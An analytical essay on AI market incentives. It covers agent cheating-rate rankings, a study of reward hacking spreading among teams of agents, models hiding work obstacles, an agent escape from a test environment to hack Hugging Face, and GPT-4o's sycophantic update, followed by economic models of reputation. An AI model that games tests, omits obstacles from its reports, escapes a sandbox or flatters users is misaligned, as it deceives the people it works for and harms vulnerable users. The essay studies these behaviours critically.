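The figures below come from Gray Swan, except those for the Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The Claude and Grok figures come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the results, and the Gemini figure comes from Faisal.

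| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places among 20 models. Google's models differ from one another almost as much as the whole field does, so a buyer can't judge a model by its developer alone.

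An average cheating rate of 0.8% across 25 scenarios could mean that a model cheats in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. A company whose work resembles that scenario would see much more cheating than the ranking suggests. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate may also be low partly because the model can recognise tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays OpenAI's finding that it showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra.

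Agents can cheat much more often when they work in teams. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. When Vaid told the agents that work passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before any of them had seen another agent's work. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and 34% of agents cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat. The habit carried over to new problems, where the rate of cheating was 70% among agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted and 32% among those that had seen an empty record. A customer who runs many agents together could therefore get a lot of cheating from a model that rarely cheats when tested alone.

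### Did customers bring the improvement about?

There is some evidence that programmers noticed AI cheating in code and complained about it. Crediting the market with the fall in cheating would also require evidence that they threatened to leave and that developers fixed the fault in response. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from the website Reward Hacking in the Wild, lists 3,607 reports of misbehaving AI agents, gathered from public posts, mostly on sites that programmers use. An AI classifier labelled 217 as reward hacking and 45 as tampering with tests, and a report can carry both labels. Nobody has verified the incidents, and people who can't read code are unlikely to notice cheating and report it.

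Complaints alone are weak evidence about revenue, because these reports don't record whether the user then cancelled, switched to another developer or paid more for a model that cheats less. The classifier rated 79% of all the incidents as causing negligible or minor harm, and a user may well complain about harm that small but remain a customer. The best evidence would come from an update that changed how often a model cheats but not its price or abilities. If customers' spending then changed, it would probably be a response to the change in cheating. Developers are well placed to make this comparison because they can see what each customer spends before and after an update.

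OpenAI has at least responded publicly to what users say. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, found that most feedback on GPT-6.2 Astra was negative. At the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the company had more work to do to make its models nice to work with, and promised to make this a priority. Mowshowitz's own complaints include reward hacking and a tendency to pursue whatever an AI grader would score highly. Yet GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's test. Either the test misses much of what annoys users, or users count as cheating some behaviour that Gray Swan wouldn't.

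Developers would have reasons to reduce cheating even if no customer complained. A model that fakes its way through a training task doesn't learn to do the task, so cheating wastes expensive training and makes progress look better than it is. Developers also use their own models, so faked results can mislead them too. Cheating may also lead to worse behaviour. InternetUA mentions research that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour. It also describes an incident that July, when a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. The market in coding assistants gives a developer little reason to protect outside companies such as Hugging Face.

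Anthropic and OpenAI may have acted for all of these reasons, and the published cheating rates aren't enough to tell which ones mattered. Both companies have considerable control over how much their models cheat. According to The Decoder, the UK AI Security Institute concluded that cheating depends substantially on training techniques, not on a model's raw ability alone.

OpenAI has also held back a model before any customer had used it. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, cites a *New York Times* report that the company scrapped the release because the model didn't meet its safety standards. Concern about customers' reactions may still have played a part.

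### Why models that cheat still sell

A model that cheats in more than half of its test runs can still find customers, even if buyers can see cheating and dislike it, partly because cheating matters only in some kinds of work. Gray Swan tests agents on tasks that offer a tempting shortcut, but a company that uses a model to translate emails or sort support tickets gives it fewer chances to cheat.

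Price is another reason, at least where checking is cheap. Suppose a careful model costs $2 per task and never cheats, while a cheap one costs $0.20 and cheats half the time. The customer checks every result and reruns the task after a cheat, so the cheap model needs two attempts on average. If each check costs $0.50, a finished task costs $2.50 with the careful model and $1.40 with the cheap one. If each check takes $10 of a programmer's time, the careful model costs $12 per task and the cheap one $20.40. The cheap model saves money only when a check costs less than $1.60.

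Real checks fall at both ends of that range, and the customer can't rely on tests that the model has already learned to fool. The example also makes the cheap model look better than it is. It assumes that a second attempt is as likely to be honest as the first, but a model that cheats because the task is too hard for it will probably cheat again.

Customers don't always face this tradeoff. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol scored about as well as Anthropic's best models on most of the benchmarks OpenAI published at launch, at a much lower price. OpenAI therefore offered low cheating rates without charging more for them.

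Buyers have also had little independent information about safety. InternetUA points out that most public data on the safety of AI models comes from the developers themselves. Gray Swan's ranking had been public for less than a week by December 5, 2026, so a customer who signed a contract in the summer couldn't have consulted it. If sales of the worst performers hold up over the next year or two, buyers' ignorance will be a much less convincing explanation.

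Those buyers may be underestimating how much they can learn from a model's cheating. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that cheating on small tasks is a warning about behaviour when more is at stake. If so, the cheating that buyers notice is evidence about faults they can't see, and a company might sensibly avoid a model that cheats even if it could catch every cheat itself.

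### Obstacles that go unreported

An agent may fail to finish a task for innocent reasons, such as a missing file or a website that won't load. An honest agent tells the user what went wrong, while a less honest one does what it can and hands over the result without mentioning the problem.

In November 2026, OpenAI found that its new models were more likely to leave out obstacles that had blocked their work. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that both models did this more often than GPT-6 Astra in two tests, though they took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. They scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses the omissions under the heading "Blocker Deception".

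Customers are more likely to notice the fault that improved than the one that got worse. When an agent deletes the wrong file or sends an email without permission, it leaves evidence, and somebody will usually complain. But if it can't open one of twelve monthly sales files and adds up the other eleven without saying so, the report looks complete. The user would have to recalculate the total to discover the missing month, and someone with the skill and time to do that may not have needed the agent.

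This pattern fits the idea that developers work hardest on the faults customers see, but two tests of one generation of models are weak evidence for it. The omissions may be an accidental side effect of another change in training. A reward for finished work may also have caused them directly, because a report that mentions a gap looks less finished to whoever scores it. OpenAI's published results don't show which explanation is right. But the company looked for the fault and disclosed it, which a developer concerned only with visible faults would have had little reason to do.

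OpenAI also found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. A business that builds its own agent on the same models may have to write similar instructions itself, and will do so only if it knows about the problem.

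## Faults that users like: flattery and the GPT-4o update

Users complain about needless refusals and faked code, but they often enjoy flattery, even when it harms them. So a developer that trains its model to flatter less may lose customers.

### Asking a chatbot who was right

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often chatbots side with their users and how the users respond. The researchers first tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, counting only replies that took a clear side. On everyday requests for advice, the models approved of what the user had done or planned to do 48% more often than human advisers did. When users described harmful acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto their own work, the models approved 47% of the time.

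The models also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. This figure is weaker evidence of flattery than it looks. In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that each model had to choose one of two verdicts, so random guessing would have scored about 50%. The tested models, which include GPT-4o, the first GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, are also old by now, so their approval rates are a poor guide to the models on sale in late 2026.

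The experiments on people are less dated. The researchers ran three, with 2,405 participants in all, and registered their hypotheses and analysis plans in advance. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum, such as a quarrel over household chores or a conflict with extended family. In all four, forum users had judged the writer to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had taken the writer's side. Each participant read a reply that either approved of the writer's behaviour or faulted it, wrote a message to the other person in the dispute, and then answered questions. The first experiment also varied whether the reply was warm and chatty or neutral in tone. In the second, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had.

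In the third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict from their lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The chatbot was GPT-4o with a hidden instruction to treat the participant's actions either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

The table gives the effect of approval compared with disapproval. Trust runs from 0 to 7 and everything else from 1 to 7.

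| What participants rated | Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, label varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
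| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of coming back | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Repairing the relationship meant apologising, doing something to make things better, or changing one's own behaviour. In the live chat, participants were 10% less willing to do so after approval, and their stated likelihood of using the chatbot again was 13% higher. In messages to the other person, about 75% of participants who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one.

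Neither the tone nor the label significantly changed how participants judged their own behaviour. They trusted a reply less when they believed an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much. Many described the approving chatbot as objective, fair or honest, and in the preprint they used such words about as often for it as for the critical one. This is strong evidence that flattery is a credence attribute, since participants still took agreement for impartial advice after a whole conversation with the product.

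### What one session cannot show about demand

Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to fix the problem, because users prefer the flattering model and developers profit from what users prefer. Their experiments support the claim about users' preferences better than the claim about developers' profits.

Participants compared a chatbot that always approved with one that always disapproved, and the experiments included no balanced adviser. The researchers had considered neutral replies but found that people often read them as approval. The results therefore show that people would rather hear that they were right than that they were wrong, but don't establish that they prefer a flatterer to a good adviser.

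The participants also only stated an intention to return, and the researchers did not track whether they did. Returning was free, and they had no rival product to choose instead. A 13% higher rating therefore doesn't mean 13% more visits, let alone 13% more revenue.

Users' liking for flattery could last or fade over time. Someone who never apologises may lose a friend over it, but will probably blame the friend rather than the chatbot. Other users may get tired of praise that never varies. A developer deciding how much its model should flatter needs to know which of these is more common after six months, which a 20-minute experiment can't measure.

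Some evidence comes from longer use, but it is only correlational. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of delusions associated with AI, cites work by Moore and colleagues in which people talked for longer when a chatbot endorsed their delusions. But people deep in a delusion may both talk more and draw more endorsement from the model. An A/B test that counted return visits would avoid this problem, and OpenAI ran one in April 2025.

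### Version HH

OpenAI had been training GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, partly on users' choices between answers. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reprints a *Wall Street Journal* article describing this method. Millions of times a day, ChatGPT showed users two answers side by side, and OpenAI turned their preferences into training data. Early versions of GPT-4o that relied heavily on this data hardly improved on internal tests of science or reasoning, but people liked them far more than expected. Some staff warned that overusing such data could make the model unsafe.

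Return visits had also become an important measure inside the company. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) trace this to early 2023, when OpenAI hired an audience measurement firm to track how often people used ChatGPT. Some researchers struggled to see the point of this. By April 2025, the team that ran ChatGPT treated the share of users who came back daily or weekly as an important measure. The account comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

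For that month's update, engineers built many candidate versions of GPT-4o. Their changes included a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, adjustments to the chatbot's memory, and fresher training data. OpenAI found that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but it believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The A/B test compared a handful of candidates with the best scores on intelligence and safety. Employees called the winner HH, and four of them said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. This is better evidence of demand than the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, because it is based on what people did. But the trial was short, and HH differed from the other candidates in more than flattery.

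HH then went to the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which thought something was off. OpenAI wrote that its testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a channel on Slack, the company's messaging system, to discuss that very problem. If the employees are right, OpenAI knew what the fault was before the launch but had no measurement of it to weigh against the trial results. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists what outsiders would need to settle the matter, including who approved the update and what internal documents recorded about the risk. OpenAI has not published this information.

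The company started the rollout on Thursday, 24 April, and finished it on Friday. Restraint is profitable when g < dR + L. More frequent visits gave the company a rough measure of g, the gain from the aggressive option, but its only basis for estimating dR + L was its testers' unease.

Complaints began at once. The chatbot told one user that a café serving soggy cereal had potential. Another user said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and the chatbot replied that it was proud of them. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. That night, to limit the damage, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before every conversation. The rollback began on Monday, 28 April, and took about a day. Fortune quotes Sam Altman as saying on Tuesday that it was complete for free users and that paying users would follow.

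*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would in future give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Three days after the rollback, OpenAI published a longer account that called the launch "the wrong call". The launch process had not included a test for sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a launch were mostly about malicious users. Such a test was technically possible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the trial results look good.

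### The version that OpenAI went back to

After users punished HH, OpenAI went back to a version from late March, which employees called GG, but it also flattered users. Altman had written publicly that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company didn't want to go back further because GG was better than earlier versions at mathematics, science and coding.

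A customer can't buy those gains without the flattery if both come in the same version. This makes it hard to tell from customers' purchases what they think of either. Someone who stayed with ChatGPT in May 2025 may have liked GG's praise, tolerated it for the sake of better code, or never noticed it.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025. Nine went to hospital and three died. Such cases can't establish that the chatbot caused the crisis, and OpenAI maintains that the extent of its role is unsettled. Several families have sued the company, and the courts will have to decide that question. The cases came too late to serve as a market signal. The first odd emails from users reached Altman in March, and OpenAI was not then searching conversations for signs of psychological distress, so it could not tell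 how many such cases there were.

### GPT-5 and the return of GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI did roughly the opposite, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5, a model that validated users less and pushed back more against delusional ideas. Dataconomy's *GPT-5 debuts with new ChatGPT personalities to curb sycophancy* (2025) reports OpenAI's statement that the model's new optional personalities all met the company's internal standard on sycophancy.

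Many users hated the change. They found GPT-5 cold, and some felt they had lost a friend. Tangermann's *OpenAI Announces That It's Making GPT-5 More Sycophantic After User Backlash* notes that just over 24 hours after the company announced GPT-4o's removal, Altman promised to bring it back. It returned only for paying subscribers. OpenAI also made GPT-5 warmer, with more phrases such as "good question". Tangermann's headline calls this more sycophantic, but The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback* reports that internal tests showed no increase in flattery.

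Users clearly penalised restraint here, but it is less clear how much of their reaction was due to it. GPT-5 also gave shorter answers, and it arrived on the same day that people lost access to GPT-4o, which they had used for over a year. #keep4o, a campaign by GPT-4o users, rejects the description of the model as excessively flattering and calls it important to their professional and creative work. One man credits the model with talking him out of suicide. Outside the protest, evaluators working for Surge AI, a company that sells human feedback to AI developers, compared the two models and preferred GPT-4o only slightly, though they marked both down for sounding like a self-help pamphlet.

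OpenAI's response assumed that it could sell warmth without flattery. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues give some reason to doubt this. Participants rated a reply more highly when it agreed with them, and a friendly tone alone had little effect on their ratings. If users who said they missed GPT-4o's warmth actually missed its agreement, a warmer GPT-5 would not satisfy them for long. But tone may matter much more to someone who talks to a chatbot every evening than to a participant who reads one reply and has no relationship to lose.

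In October, Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure ever. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Turley wrote that the new, safer version was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

OpenAI also worked on safety while under pressure to reach that growth goal. In the same month it updated GPT-5 with advice from more than 170 clinicians. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that the update cut unsatisfactory replies in difficult mental health conversations by 65%. On a deliberately hard set of such conversations, the share of satisfactory replies rose from 27% for the August version to 92%. Clinicians judged that the new version gave 39 to 52% fewer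 undesirable answers than GPT-4o, depending on the topic. Although these are the company's own measurements, and the clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time, the improvement is large.

That October, Altman also said the company had mitigated the serious mental health issues and could let ChatGPT act more like a friend again. By early December Google had gained further ground, and Altman declared a "code red". In his memo, he asked for "better use of user signals", the same kind of data that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. One person who had worked on that model told the *Journal*, in the article that Low reprints, that such signals had produced a "wow" bump in daily users. OpenAI replied that it now balances user feedback against expert review and extensive testing, and that it had adjusted its training to keep the feedback from becoming too powerful.

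The rise in daily users is probably the best available evidence of what flattery was worth to OpenAI, but it is weak. An unnamed employee reported the rise without giving a number, and it covers everything the signals changed, including improvements nobody would call flattery. The signals also did not secure the company's growth. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) relays that ChatGPT missed its target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025.

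### The last 0.1%

OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It explained that newer models offered the warmth and help with creative work that people had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

That percentage makes the model look less popular than it was. To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved*, a reprint from the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that only people who paid at least $20 a month could use GPT-4o, and that they had to pick it from a submenu for every new chat. Most of the users counted in the percentage never had the choice. If one user in twenty was a subscriber (an invented figure), 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could have chosen GPT-4o, and that 2% would be people who kept selecting it day after day.

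*Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the number of these users at about 100,000, and the *Journal* puts it at possibly hundreds of thousands. At $20 a month, 100,000 subscribers bring in $24 million a year. OpenAI would lose that much only if all of them cancelled, and some had already started building copies of GPT-4o through its paid API, where the model remained available.

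By early 2026, withdrawing GPT-4o would cost OpenAI at most a small sum for a company of its size, while the expected cost of keeping it was growing. People briefed on the decision told the *Journal* that OpenAI was retiring the model partly because it found the potential for harm difficult to contain. A judge had just consolidated 13 lawsuits over ChatGPT, and the plaintiffs' lawyers took credit for the retirement. OpenAI had no such reason to withdraw the model in August 2025, when protests led it to restore GPT-4o within about a day. It retired the model once most users had moved to a newer one they liked well enough.

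### Strong incentives on what can be measured

Two ideas from economics help explain the case, and each points to a different cause. The first concerns mistakes that a company makes against its own interest. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmström and Milgrom (1991) studied an employer who can measure only some of the tasks among which a worker divides attention. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Teachers would spend more time on what the test covers and less on curiosity or clear expression, which it does not measure.

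In the simplest version there is one measured task and one unmeasured task. The worker does some of the unmeasured work without any bonus, out of interest or professional pride. Let B₁ be the value to the employer of one more unit of measured work and B₂ the value of one more unit of unmeasured work. Let k be the number of units of unmeasured work that the worker drops for each extra unit of measured work. Leaving aside the worker's dislike of risk, which would lower the answer further, the best bonus per unit of measured work is

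B₁ − kB₂

Suppose a product team can work on bringing users back, which the company measures, or on making the chatbot candid, which it doesn't. A unit of work on return visits is worth $10 to the company, and a unit of work on candour is worth $15. If each extra unit of work on return visits displaces 0.4 units of work on candour, the best bonus for that unit is $10 − 0.4 × $15 = $4, rather than $10. If it displaces 0.7 units, the same calculation gives −$0.50, so the company does best to pay no bonus for return visits.

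The theory applies to both OpenAI's teams and the model they trained. The teams had goals for daily users and none for candour. The theory fits the model less literally, because a model has no working hours to divide between tasks and no professional pride. But a reply can't praise a bad business plan and also tell the user that the plan is bad, so a stronger reward for approval displaces candour in much the same way. OpenAI strengthened the reward for approval when it added the thumbs-up signal, without increasing the reward for candour.

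How much pleasing the user displaces being right depends on the request, much as it did with the reward models that Shapira and colleagues studied. When a user asks for working code, the two mostly coincide, and k is close to zero or even negative. When the user wants advice on relationships or medication, k is probably much higher.

Holmström and Milgrom's analysis also suggests remedies, several of which OpenAI adopted after the rollback. The company began to measure the neglected task by adding sycophancy tests to its launch process, and it reduced the influence of user feedback in training. Another remedy is to give hard-to-measure tasks to separate people, so that nobody has to trade them off against a bonus. OpenAI already had a separate team judging ChatGPT's tone, but the team could only advise, and OpenAI followed the trial results when they conflicted with the team's judgement.

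B₂ is the value of candour to the company, not to its users. If candour earned OpenAI nothing, the best bonus would be the full B₁, and the company would be making no mistake by pushing as hard as it could for return visits. The theory explains why the April launch was an error by OpenAI's own standards, but not why a company might knowingly go on flattering people.

### The user who is about to leave

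Spence (1975) offers a reason in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation*. A firm that sells one version of a product to everybody at one price cares how much its marginal customer values an improvement, not how much its average customer does. The marginal customer is only just willing to buy, and so determines how much the firm can charge without losing sales.

Let P(x, q) be the price at which a firm can sell x units of quality q. This is also what the product is worth to the marginal buyer. The firm improves quality until the cost of a little more equals

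x · ∂P(x, q)/∂q

which is the marginal buyer's extra willingness to pay, multiplied by the number of buyers. For society as a whole, the firm should add up what the improvement is worth to each buyer separately:

∫₀ˣ ∂P(v, q)/∂q dv

The two amounts are equal only if the marginal buyer values the improvement as much as the average buyer. If the people who gain most from it would have bought the product anyway, the firm provides too little of it.

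OpenAI has published an estimate of how many people might gain most from less flattery. In any given week, around 0.07% of ChatGPT's users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users. OpenAI warns that such rare conversations are hard to detect and that its method produces false alarms. The figure also includes many people who would have been unwell without ChatGPT. But it may understate how many people are at risk. Clinicians told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people prone to delusional thinking, perhaps 5 to 15% of the population, were among the most vulnerable to constant validation.

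Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 subscribers, and 0.07% of them, or seven people, are vulnerable in this way. Its developer can make the chatbot more candid at no cost. The change is worth $5,000 a month to each of the seven because it lowers their risk of a breakdown. The other 9,993 enjoy the chatbot slightly less and value it at $1 a month less. The change is worth making, since it creates $35,000 of value a month and destroys about $10,000. But the marginal subscriber is almost certainly one of the 9,993, and to keep that person the developer would have to cut the price by $1 for everyone, which would cost it $10,000 a month. It therefore leaves the chatbot as it is, and would do so even if it could measure the harm perfectly.

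An A/B test that counts return visits has the same bias. Its result depends only on people who return under one version but not the other, so someone who would open ChatGPT every day under either version has no effect on it. Yet the people at greatest risk may be the ones who come back regardless. In late 2024 OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely people may use chatbots more, so the study doesn't show that heavy use caused the harm. The direction of causation doesn't matter for Spence's argument, because in both cases the vulnerable users are not the ones about to leave.

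If every user with possible signs of psychosis or mania had left ChatGPT for good, the loss would have offset about one seventieth of the October goal of a 5% increase in users. The comparison is rough because the 0.07% refers to weekly users and the goal to daily ones. A company that looked only at the number of users would hardly notice the loss.

Spence assumed that buyers know the quality of what they buy, so his theory is too optimistic here. A user who believes that a chatbot has revealed the secrets of the universe won't pay extra for one that disagrees. Even if all 10,000 subscribers in the example were vulnerable, the developer might see no demand for candour.

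The theory may be too pessimistic in another respect, because a developer doesn't have to sell everybody the same version. OpenAI lets GPT-5 users choose a personality and adjust its warmth, and it routes some sensitive conversations to models it considers safer. Rerouting can protect the seven without annoying the 9,993, provided the company can tell them apart. The personality controls are a more doubtful safeguard, since the people who most want validation can select the friendliest setting.

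### Did the market work after all?

The events of April 2025 also allow a more favourable reading. Users noticed the flattery within hours and ridiculed it in public. OpenAI decided to withdraw the update three days after starting the rollout, before any court or regulator could have acted. Few industries correct a fault that quickly. On this view, the company misjudged what its customers wanted, they told it so, and it changed the product and the way it tests new versions.

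Complaints about the GPT-4o update made a poor product embarrassing for OpenAI, and the sycophancy tests it added afterwards have presumably protected people who never complained. The case also shows that some flattery is not a credence attribute, because users can recognise it without expert knowledge, as when a chatbot praises a plan to sell soggy cereal.

But users punished only the flattery that they could recognise. GG also flattered them, and it stayed in use. Georgetown Law reports AI experts' warning that models may become more skilful flatterers, which would make the next case harder to spot. A developer might respond to HH's reception by reducing flattery, or only by making it less obvious.

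The people who complained were also not typical users. Users in the trial had liked HH and come back to it more often, and they did not know they were judging a controversial update. Some critics on X and Reddit baited the chatbot with absurd questions for fun. Both groups were real customers, but a company that wants more daily users has more reason to listen to those in the trial.

Four months later, vocal users made the opposite demand, that OpenAI bring back GPT-4o, and the company gave in faster than it had in April. Users seem to protest on social media when a model suddenly becomes more or less flattering, so a developer that increased flattery a little with every update might never provoke a protest.

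The favourable reading would be much stronger if OpenAI had lost subscribers because of HH. The company watched usage and feedback over that weekend but has never published what it saw. It could also follow users who happened to receive a less flattering version in a trial and report whether they were still subscribers a year later. If more of them stayed than users of the more flattering version, then the April 2025 update resulted from a measurement error that better data would correct, and a patient company would flatter users less without being forced to.

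## Reputation as a reason to be careful

A patient company gains from treating its customers well only if they keep paying more than it costs to serve them. Economists worked out this logic around 1980 for ordinary goods such as hamburgers and washing machines. Their theory assumes selfish managers and leaves out the courts, so any care it predicts comes from the fear of losing customers. It also predicts when that fear will be too weak to make a company careful.

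### Why good quality needs a profit margin

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, assume conditions that favour buyers in almost every way. Buyers can't judge quality before they pay, but if a company cheats one customer, all the others know by the next period and never trust its promises again. The company also can't return to the industry under a new name.

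Even when cheating on quality drives customers away, companies would cheat if competition had pushed the price of a good product down to what it costs to make. At that price an honest company earns only a normal return, so it has nothing to lose when its customers leave, while a company that cheats keeps one period's savings. Buyers can foresee this, so they pay only for the minimum quality that they can check before buying, and companies supply nothing better.

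A price above cost solves the problem by giving the company a stream of profit that it would lose by cheating. The company keeps its promise as long as that stream is worth more than what it would save by cheating. The margin above cost is called the reputation premium, and Klein and Leffler compare it to "protection money".

Competitors can't win customers just by undercutting a seller who charges the premium, because buyers who know what good quality costs will take a low price as evidence that the seller has too little to lose. Companies compete instead by spending on things that would be worthless if their customers left, such as a logo, an expensive sign or advertising, and this spending serves as collateral. Much of an AI developer's spending would make poor collateral. A developer that lost its customers could rent its data-centre capacity to somebody else. A trained model would lose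 more of its value, but newer models soon make it obsolete anyway.

Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, treats the price premium for high quality as a return on an earlier investment. A newcomer has no record, so it must sell good products at the price of bad ones until buyers learn their quality, and the premium it earns later only makes up for this early loss. A careful new AI developer would therefore need investors willing to cover its early losses.

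### How large the margin must be

Suppose a developer sells one subscription per period at a price p. The subscription costs the developer c_H if it trains its model cautiously and c_L if it doesn't, where c_H includes any revenue it gives up by being cautious. The discount factor δ is the value today of a dollar of profit in the next period. If the developer stops being cautious for a period, buyers find out with probability d, and then they all leave for good.

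1. A cautious developer earns p − c_H in every period. From the next period onwards, those profits are worth δ(p − c_H)/(1 − δ) today.
2. Dropping restraint for one period saves c_H − c_L.
3. It also puts the future profits at risk, and the expected loss is dδ(p − c_H)/(1 − δ).
4. The developer stays cautious if the saving is no greater than the expected loss. Solving for the margin gives

p − c_H ≥ [(1 − δ)/(δd)](c_H − c_L)

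A developer that finds one careless period unprofitable will find each later one unprofitable too, so the condition also rules out permanent carelessness. This condition is a special case of the earlier condition g < dR + L, where g is the saving c_H − c_L, R is the value of the future profits, and L is zero because the theory leaves out the courts.

Shapiro's 1980 draft, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, leads to the same formula, with the interest rate r in place of (1 − δ)/δ. The required margin is then r/d times the cost of restraint, so it depends on how the interest rate compares with the chance of discovery.

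With δ = 0.95 and a cost gap of $1, a margin of about $0.11 is enough to keep the developer cautious if buyers have a 50% chance of finding out in each period. If the chance is 1%, the margin must be about $5.26.

### Common faults and rare ones

Reputation works well against common faults that people can trace to their source. If a coding assistant fakes results so often that customers will probably notice within a year, almost any profitable developer has enough to lose. If buyers have only a 1% chance of discovering a fault, the developer needs a margin of more than five times the cost of restraint. A developer with a smaller margin earns more by dropping its restraint, so a buyer who worked this out wouldn't believe its promises.

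Shapiro uses a safety feature as his example of an attribute that is hard to detect even after purchase. In his theory, reputation therefore protects buyers least on such credence attributes, which include much of what people mean by AI safety.

The severity of a fault doesn't change this result, because the most customers can do is leave, and the condition already assumes that they all leave forever. Suppose a fault has a 1% chance each year of causing a disaster that everybody would trace to the developer. If the disaster happened, the developer would lose all its future profit, and no more, whether ten people died or ten thousand.

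Real customers are more forgiving. If discovery drives away only a tenth of them, a 50% chance of discovery has the same effect as a 5% chance of losing them all, and the margin required in the example rises from $0.11 to $1.05. Delay also weakens the threat of losing customers. If buyers always find out, but only after 24 periods, the required margin is about $2.42 under Shapiro's formula for delays. Shapiro (1982) concludes more generally in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* that reputation works imperfectly because it rewards quality only after a lag.

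A fault that rarely affects any one user can still occur often across a whole service. Each victim sees what looks like an isolated incident, so the chance of discovery, d, depends on whether somebody collects the cases, as the *New York Times* did with mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Such investigations raise d even if the product does not change.

Reputation can work even when buyers don't identify faults correctly. *Reputation and Product Quality* (Rogerson, 1983) studies markets where customers judge quality imperfectly even after use. Good companies still end up with more customers, because fewer leave dissatisfied and word of mouth brings in more. But this requires bad products to disappoint people more often than good ones. A product that flatters its users can disappoint them less often than a better one, and then word of mouth favours the worse product.

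### Learning from breakthroughs and from breakdowns

Klein and Leffler assume that a company chooses its quality afresh in every period. *Reputation for Quality* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2013) assumes instead that quality lasts for a while and depends on past investment. Buyers see neither the investment nor the quality, and a company's reputation is the probability they assign to its product being good.

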